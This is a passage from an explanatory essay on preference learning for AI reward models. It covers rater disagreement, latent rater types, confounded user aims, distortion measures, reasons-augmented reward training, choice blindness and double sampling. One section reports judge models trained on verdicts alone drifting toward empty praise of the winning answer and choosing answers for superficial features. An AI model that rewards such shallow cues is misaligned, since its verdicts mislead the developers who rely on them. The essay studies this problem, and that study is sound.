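| Half always prefer answer 1, half always prefer answer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

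The right response to the disagreement depends on the case. If raters are wavering, a developer could treat the disagreement as noise, but if they form two firm camps, the developer should consider giving each camp a different answer. If nobody has a preference, the chatbot might do better to ask the user what they want. The paper proves that when two cases produce the same forced choices, no test based on those choices can reliably tell them apart, however many raters take part.

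### Asking again, and letting people abstain

The last two columns of the table suggest how to collect better data. If the same rater judges the same comparison twice, and their two answers are independent given their type, the average product of the answers for that type is m². Averaging over all types gives

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ²,

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two answers, each +1 or −1. This is the covariance between a rater's two answers. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves.

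Suppose 70% of raters choose answer 1, so μ is 0.4. Two different raters will disagree 42% of the time. If raters contradict their own earlier answer 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.20), or 0.44. But α could be anything from 0 to 0.40, because we can't tell by asking again whether a rater wavers or doesn't care.

An option to abstain lets a developer measure α directly. If 55% choose answer 1, 15% choose answer 2 and 30% abstain, then α is 0.30 and μ is again 0.4. This option alone adds no information about whether those who chose would choose the same way again, so a developer needs both kinds of data to find all three quantities.

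The results rely on two assumptions that real raters may not satisfy. The first is that people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference, but three quarters of them pick the longer answer to be safe, while the other 60% are evenly split between preferring the longer and the shorter answer. The longer answer will win 60% of the time even though the true aggregate preference is zero. The second is that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given their type. If people remember what they chose and try to be consistent, raters who waver will look like two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

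The tests in the paper don't address these problems, because they use simulated data from its own model. In one test, a rule given only forced choices did little better than chance at picking the right response to disagreement, while a rule also given repeat answers and abstentions reliably picked it. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how people behave. The method could also need a lot of data. Suppose τ and α are each 0.1 away from the thresholds at which the developer would respond differently. To guarantee the right response to a single comparison with 95% probability, the paper's formulas require about 61,000 forced choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 choices with an option to abstain. These are cautious upper limits, but most prompts in a real dataset get only a few ratings.

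Even a perfect estimate of τ doesn't explain why raters disagree. Raters who consistently prefer different answers may want different things or may have read the instructions differently.

### Finding the types of rater

A developer who knows that disagreement among raters is lasting may want to know what each type of rater prefers. Two-way choices can't reveal this if each rater makes only one, as noted in the discussion of latent classes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a simple example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If half the raters have one set of preference weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of answers will split 50-50, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent.

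They show that choices among three answers can solve this. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long. Half the raters prefer longer answers by 2 units of log-odds per step, and the other half prefer shorter ones by the same amount.

| Raters | Choose short | Choose medium | Choose long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite types | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medium answer would win half the time in a two-way choice against either of the others, but it does badly in three-way choices because hardly anyone ranks it first.

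The proof, which comes from earlier work in economics, assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that raters' preferences are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. Two-way choices can also work if each rater makes many varied ones, but the number needed per rater grows with the number of weights in the reward function, and a realistic model could have a very large number of weights.

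Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and the learner used expectation-maximisation to identify the personalities. When users chose among three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell slightly for the third, from 65.1% to 63.4%. The third option made up for only part of the missing information, since models trained with the users' true personalities reached 71% to 77%.

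### When users write their own prompts

Chatbot companies often collect comparisons from their own users, who write a prompt and then choose between two answers to it. These users' preferences are probably related to their prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers, which makes expertise a confounder.

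A reward model trained on this data may learn to reward technical answers to technical questions. That works for the experts, but a worried parent who asks a technical question after reading a hospital letter might want a simple explanation. The data would include few such parents, and the record would not distinguish them from doctors.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which a reward model could correctly predict what people would choose if the developer assigned the texts:

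- The recorded choice is the one the rater would make if assigned those texts.
- No unrecorded factor affects both the texts a rater sees and the rater's preferences.
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset of whole texts could meet the last condition, because it would have to include every possible prompt. The paper instead assumes that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, determines the reward, and that every combination of those features can appear. If the developer knows each user's aim, the second condition only has to hold among users with the same aim, but every combination of features must then appear for each aim.

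Even a strong correlation between features can reduce accuracy, mainly on data where the features pull in opposite directions. In one of their experiments, the true reward depended on how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions. As the training correlation between these features rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where they pulled in opposite directions, but only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new data of the same kind as the training data. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on was 0.63, so a strong correlation isn't an extreme case.

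Kobalczyk and van der Schaar returned to the helpfulness and harmlessness data to study the effect of users' aims. They treated the two instructions as the aims of two kinds of user. In the original data, the aim always matches the type of prompt, because raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an expanded version with synthetic labels for the opposite aim, so they could vary how often aim and prompt matched. They trained each model on 30,000 comparisons.

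The simple model in the table received the user's aim as an extra input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each aim, and its training penalised it for keeping information from the text that could reveal the aim. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Aim matched prompt in training | Simple model, matched tests | Adversarial model, matched tests | Simple model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, mismatched tests |
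|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |

When aim and prompt always matched, both models did little better than guessing on mismatched cases. A developer who tested them only on matched cases would not discover this. The adversarial design didn't help until the data included some mismatched cases, but when 20% were mismatched, the adversarial model achieved most of the improvement that came from full randomisation. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by asking some users to rate answers to other people's prompts.

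The experiment gave the models an important advantage by supplying each user's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real developers usually don't know it. They suggest inferring aims from a user's history or demographics, or asking users to explain their choices.

### Is an aggregate preference enough?

A developer might reply that a general assistant has to serve everyone, so it only needs to know what people prefer overall. In one sense, comparisons do provide this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that they determine how likely a typical rater is to prefer one answer to another for a given prompt, whatever the reasons. As with the doctors, this is enough to predict choices as long as the users and prompts resemble those in the data.

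Following the majority also has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility favours b in the 80-20 example only because a fifth of the population cares ten times as much as everyone else, and a developer may not want to reward people for having strong feelings.

But a Bradley-Terry model can misrepresent even the aggregate. In the example with three answers, b always beats c and a usually beats b. Under Bradley-Terry, a would then always beat c, but a actually wins only 60% of the time.

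The aggregate can also be a poor guide to how well an assistant serves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe standard training as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" user who represents everybody. They measure the cost by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 1 changes the log-odds of a choice by β. With one comparison per person, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

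(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

In the noisy version of the 80-20 example, β is 10. If each person's less preferred answer counts as zero, a gives an average utility of 0.08 and b gives 0.20, so choosing a has a distortion of 2.5. The formula gives a worst case of about 5. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, achieves this limit. Standard RLHF has a worst case at least about twice as bad when β is large, and much worse again when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. A better worst case doesn't fix every example, though. Nash learning would also choose a here, because most people prefer it.

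Asking the same person more than once can recover the missing information about strength of preference. If someone chooses a with probability p, the strength of their preference in log-odds is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k,

summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since p^k is the probability of choosing a k times in a row, the learner can estimate each term from runs of identical answers. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed for each user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. In their simulations, one method used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average.

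This too assumes that repeat answers are independent, and strong preferences take more repeats to measure. Existing data also has few repeats of any kind. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

The weakest part of the developer's reply is the assumption that everyone must get the same answers. Many chatbots already store information about their users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user who prefer different answers. Each type gets a utility of 1 from the answer it prefers and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats the two types alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while one that can tell them apart achieves 1.

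The method learns from one comparison per user and the groups that user belongs to. The test used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single choice of coffee would have given an average utility 8% higher than the method achieved, and 28% higher than Nash learning achieved when it ignored the groups.

The groups must be chosen in advance, and membership must be related to what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it isn't, the worst case is no better than when everyone gets the same answers. For example, a college admissions chatbot given its users' family incomes could tell low-income students about Pell Grants, even if most raters would rather not hear about them. Giving it only users' favourite colours would not help.

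## Asking people for their reasons

Repeat ratings and an option to abstain can show how firm a rater's preference is, but not why the rater holds it. The obvious way to find out is to ask, and researchers have begun to train reward models on the answers.

### Training a reward model on reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the annotator sees, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can therefore predict every choice from colour alone, and it may later prefer a small red box to a large blue one. More comparisons of the same kind won't correct this, but a short reason such as "it picks up the large box" might.

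Their method, ReCouPLe, trains a network to turn a recording of the robot's movements into a list of numbers, φ. A language model, which stays fixed during training, turns the description of the task into a second list, θ, and the annotator's reason into a third, ψ. The reward is φ·θ, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

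φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

This splits the reward into φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. Training pushes the first part to predict the annotator's choice by itself, and penalises any difference in the second part between the two recordings. Suppose the red box's reward is higher by 2 because of its size and by 3 because of its colour, and the annotator gives size as the reason. The penalty for the colour difference is 3² = 9, so training shrinks that difference and relies on size instead.

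However, the network can't learn what "large" looks like from the reason alone. If it trained on a single task, it could learn that the reason refers to redness. ReCouPLe probably avoids this because it trains on several tasks that share a reason but have opposite colours. In the experiments, the larger cube was red when the task was to pick it up and blue when the task was to place it in a bin.

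Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a standard reward model was right 54% of the time, a standard model trained on both tasks 60%, and ReCouPLe 82%. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 200, the standard two-task model improved only from 57% to 69%, while ReCouPLe improved from 73% to 91%. After training on three other tasks, ReCouPLe judged a new task more accurately (66% against 55%), and robots trained on its rewards performed up to twice as well on that task. ReCouPLe still reached 78% on the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

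But a program, rather than people, supplied all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it attached "the cube is larger" to every comparison. In the other tasks, it picked a reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward that differed most between the two recordings. The gains are therefore those a developer could expect when the reasons are always true.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people made 350 comparisons between routes taken by a simulated off-road robot, and tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Nayak and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the tags, then trained robots on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators compared the resulting routes without knowing which robot had produced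 them.

| How the reward model was trained | Approval, learned reward × 0.1 | Approval, learned reward × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Regularisation here means penalising large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one moment to the next. Reasons doubled approval in one column and nearly tripled it in the other, but regularisation alone did at least as well, and adding reasons to it made little difference. The tags may have helped mainly by stabilising a network trained on only 315 comparisons, rather than by revealing what people wanted.

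The evidence for written reasons is stronger in language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers and explained their choice. They had a language model break each explanation into separate points, then trained judge models that list their reasons before giving a verdict. A judge's reward in training was

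(match with the expert's points) × (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if not).

The score is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons first. If the expert made four points, and the first and third of the judge's reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a hard test for such judges, from 70.0% to 79.1% for one model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a larger one. A chatbot trained with the larger judge scored 69% on creative writing instead of 62%.

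Training on verdicts alone also made the judges' reasons worse. The share of the experts' points that a judge reproduced fell from 25% to 21%, whereas training on reasons raised it to 37%. After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the judges' reasons just praised the winner, up from 18%. In one of the paper's examples, an expert preferred a set of adverts because the other set left out the product's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini model chose the same set, but because of its emoji and clear labels. A reward model that learned to reward emoji from such cases would have learned a false preference, like the doctors' apparent preference for giving Treatment A to old patients.

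The improvement may not carry over well to other people's reasons. On creative-writing comparisons from different annotators, the share of points reproduced rose only from 24% to 25%. The method also assumes that the reasons the experts wrote down are their actual reasons for choosing.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Psychologists have long doubted this assumption. In the first experiment on choice blindness, published in 2005, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, then explained their choice while holding the photo. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photo of the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and some people praised features that only the rejected face had.

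In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained half of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

Language models, with some manual checks, then sorted the workers' reasons by which answer they described. In 21% of the swaps, the reasons fitted only the rejected answer. One worker had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a muddled alternative that called Lucifer a planet. In 34.5%, the reasons fitted the original choice, even though the worker hadn't objected. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Of the specific reasons given without an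 objection, 62% described the answer the worker had really chosen.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The usual accuracy test barely showed the problem, since reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing the 30% of labels where the preference was least clear removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% where it was clearest left most of it.

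The study implies that a fluent, specific reason for a choice is weak evidence that the reason influenced it. It doesn't imply that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because Wu introduced these reversals after the workers had clicked on the answers they preferred.

People may also notice more than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between photographs or faces, swapped their choices, and measured their pupils. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person said anything, and participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed. The groups were small, and one comparison had only 11 people. If people stay silent out of politeness or indifference, their explanations are insincere rather than mistaken, which is no better for a learner but might be easier to prevent.

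The best evidence for asking people comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. It fell only slightly when the researchers excluded people who had relied on a single attribute. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't simply inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

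Morris and colleagues asked about a fixed list of attributes over many choices, while Wu asked for a free-form explanation of one choice between unfamiliar texts. A learner will therefore probably get more reliable answers by asking doctors how much blood pressure mattered across their patients than by asking them to justify a single prescription.

### Volunteers and a random sample

Even if every stated reason is true, the people who offer one may not be typical. Suppose doctors volunteer a reason 80% of the time when they gave A for low pressure and 20% of the time otherwise, the same pattern that inflated the weight on low pressure earlier. From 10,000 decisions, the learner receives 3,350 reasons and again estimates the weight at 5.78 instead of the true 4.39. Collecting more reasons in this pattern makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centered on 5.78.

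Requiring a reason every time doesn't solve this, because people stop answering properly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose software prompted staff for a reason whenever they overrode a drug warning. In about 4.2 million overrides, staff gave no reason 38% of the time and chose "physician approved override" from a menu 43% of the time. They typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, providers chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation only 18 times.

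A better approach is to pick a small number of decisions at random and ask about those. A lottery ignores both the treatment and the pressure, so the recording rates for A and B are equal at each pressure and the bias disappears. If the learner asks about 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions and everyone answers, it can expect 225 patients with low pressure on A and 25 on B, and 75 and 675 among the rest. The estimated weight is 4.39, with a standard error of

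√(1/225 + 1/25 + 1/75 + 1/675) = 0.24.

| Source of reasons | Reasons received | Estimated weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, from 10,000 decisions | 3,350 | 5.78 | 0.17 |
| Volunteers, from 1,000,000 decisions | 335,000 | 5.78 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 decisions picked at random from 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.39 | 0.24 |
| Volunteers, plus 1,000 picked from the 6,650 silent decisions | 4,350 | 4.39 | 0.18 |

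The last row keeps the volunteered reasons and uses all the questions on decisions recorded without a reason. Each answer counts as 6.65 decisions because it also represents decisions without reasons that were not followed up. Statisticians call this double sampling. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Double sampling for informatively missing data* that it identifies the full distribution even when data are missing not at random. The original record lacks only the distribution of the missing values among the cases where they are missing, and the follow-up supplies it.

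The proof needs two conditions. First, every kind of silent case must have some chance of being selected, which the researcher can ensure. Second, among silent cases with the same recorded features, whether the researcher obtains the missing value must not depend on that value. The researcher can't guarantee this if people may refuse to answer.

### Refusals and false answers

If doctors refuse to answer more often after giving B, or more often when pressure was normal, the weight from a simple random sample is still right, by the result for recording rates described earlier. But if doctors who gave A for low pressure answer 90% of the time and everyone else answers 60% of the time, the estimate rises by ln(0.9/0.6) to 4.80. If refusals follow the same pattern as volunteering, the estimate returns to 5.78, and the lottery removes none of the bias.

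The learner can at least bound the error that refusals cause, because it knows how many people refused and which treatment they had chosen. If 5% refuse at random, and the learner allows for any possible answers from them, the weight lies between 3.3 and 4.5. If 20% refuse, the range is 1.6 to 4.9. Both ranges ignore sampling error. Persuading a few more doctors to answer can therefore help more than asking many more of them. Levis and colleagues also point out that some follow-up, such as reading charts by hand, doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to take part.

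Random selection doesn't correct false answers. If doctors misremember the pressure in 5% of cases, the estimated weight falls from 4.39 to 3.38, because the few patients with low pressure who got B are mixed with many whose pressure was misremembered as low. Rationalising has the opposite effect. If a fifth of the doctors whose choice didn't suit the patient's pressure report the pressure that would have justified it, the estimated weight rises to 4.91 and the doctors appear more consistent than they were.

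### Forecasts that outcomes can check

Unlike a reason, a forecast can be publicly shown to be wrong. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) studies whether an observer can work out who is better informed, a decision-maker or an adviser, such as a government and its opposition. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more. The observer sees both sides' choices, but only the result of the option that the decision-maker took.

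If both sides simply recommend what they think best, the answer can be no. In Babichenko's example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 3 or 1. The two sides' choices fall into three equally common patterns.

| Decision-maker takes | Adviser recommends | Chance that risky pays 3, if the adviser knows more | Chance that risky pays 3, if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
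| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

When the decision-maker and the adviser disagree, the adviser is right in one case and wrong in the other. But the decision-maker takes the safe option, so nobody sees how the risky one would have turned out. The observer sees a risky result only in the last row, where the two cases are identical. The observer therefore can't distinguish a decision-maker with good hidden reasons from one who is ignoring better advice, however long the record is.

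Babichenko also considers people who care only about winning the observer's approval. The observer scores both sides each round and picks the one with the better average. If both sides choose at the same time, some scoring rule identifies the better-informed one, but it can encourage terrible decisions. Under the rule in the paper, a decision-maker who knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1 takes the better option only 10% of the time. With two options, no such rule can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the achievable benefit, and a coin flip already guarantees half. If one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring rule can identify the better-informed side in general.

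This changes if both sides make public forecasts. Babichenko suggests asking them to predict the result of whichever option the decision-maker takes, then comparing their average squared errors. In the last row of the table, a better-informed decision-maker would forecast an average of 2.6. The adviser, who in that case thinks a payoff of 3 has a 60% chance, would forecast 2.2 and have a larger error. If the adviser is better informed, both forecast 2.6, so the observer should resolve ties in the adviser's favour.

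In this example, the remedy works only if the adviser ignores the decision-maker's choice. An adviser who infers from the choice that the decision-maker had reasons for taking the risk would also forecast 2.6, leaving no difference between the forecasts. The decision-maker could restore the difference by sometimes taking the risky option against their own judgement, but this would leave the public somewhat worse off.

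Forecasts could also help a learner infer goals. In the earlier heart attack example, the learner misjudged the doctor's threshold because it knew only the charted risk. If doctors stated their own risk estimate before each decision, the learner could infer the threshold from those estimates instead, though it would still need some uncertain cases. Outcomes would show whether the estimates were honest.

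### Cost, privacy and the effect of being asked

Asking doctors about 1,000 decisions, at two minutes a question, would take about 33 hours of their time, and halving the standard error would take four times as long. Wang, Liu and colleagues say the main limit on their method is its need for high-quality human annotation. Even the best of the 19 language models they tested, mostly from 2025, reproduced only about 40% of the experts' points, so language models aren't yet an obvious substitute.

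Asking for reasons on a random sample of decisions also protects privacy better than asking about every decision, since the learner collects sensitive facts about a tenth as many patients. The learner can ask a narrow question, such as whether the pressure was low, and keep the answer out of the chart. Clinicians who leave domestic violence out of notes that patients can read might disclose it under those conditions. If they still refuse, the sample will be missing the same awkward reasons that the record is.

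Asking people for their reasons can change what they choose. Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend collecting reasons partly because it makes annotators more careful. That improves the labels, but a learner studying how doctors ordinarily choose would be using unusually careful decisions. Explaining a choice might also alter later ones. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people came to like a rejected option more after explaining why they had supposedly chosen it. The effect may be brief or uncommon. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) secretly altered people's ratings of faces in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. Participants missed about 41% of the changes but later adopted the false rating in only 3% of trials.

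The learner can run the lottery after the doctor has entered a decision, so that the result doesn't influence that decision. But doctors who know they may be questioned could still start choosing whatever is easiest to defend. To check for this, the hospital could exempt some wards at random and compare their prescriptions with those in the other wards. If doctors give A to 30% of patients in the exempt wards and 36% elsewhere, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, then the questions have changed what doctors prescribe.
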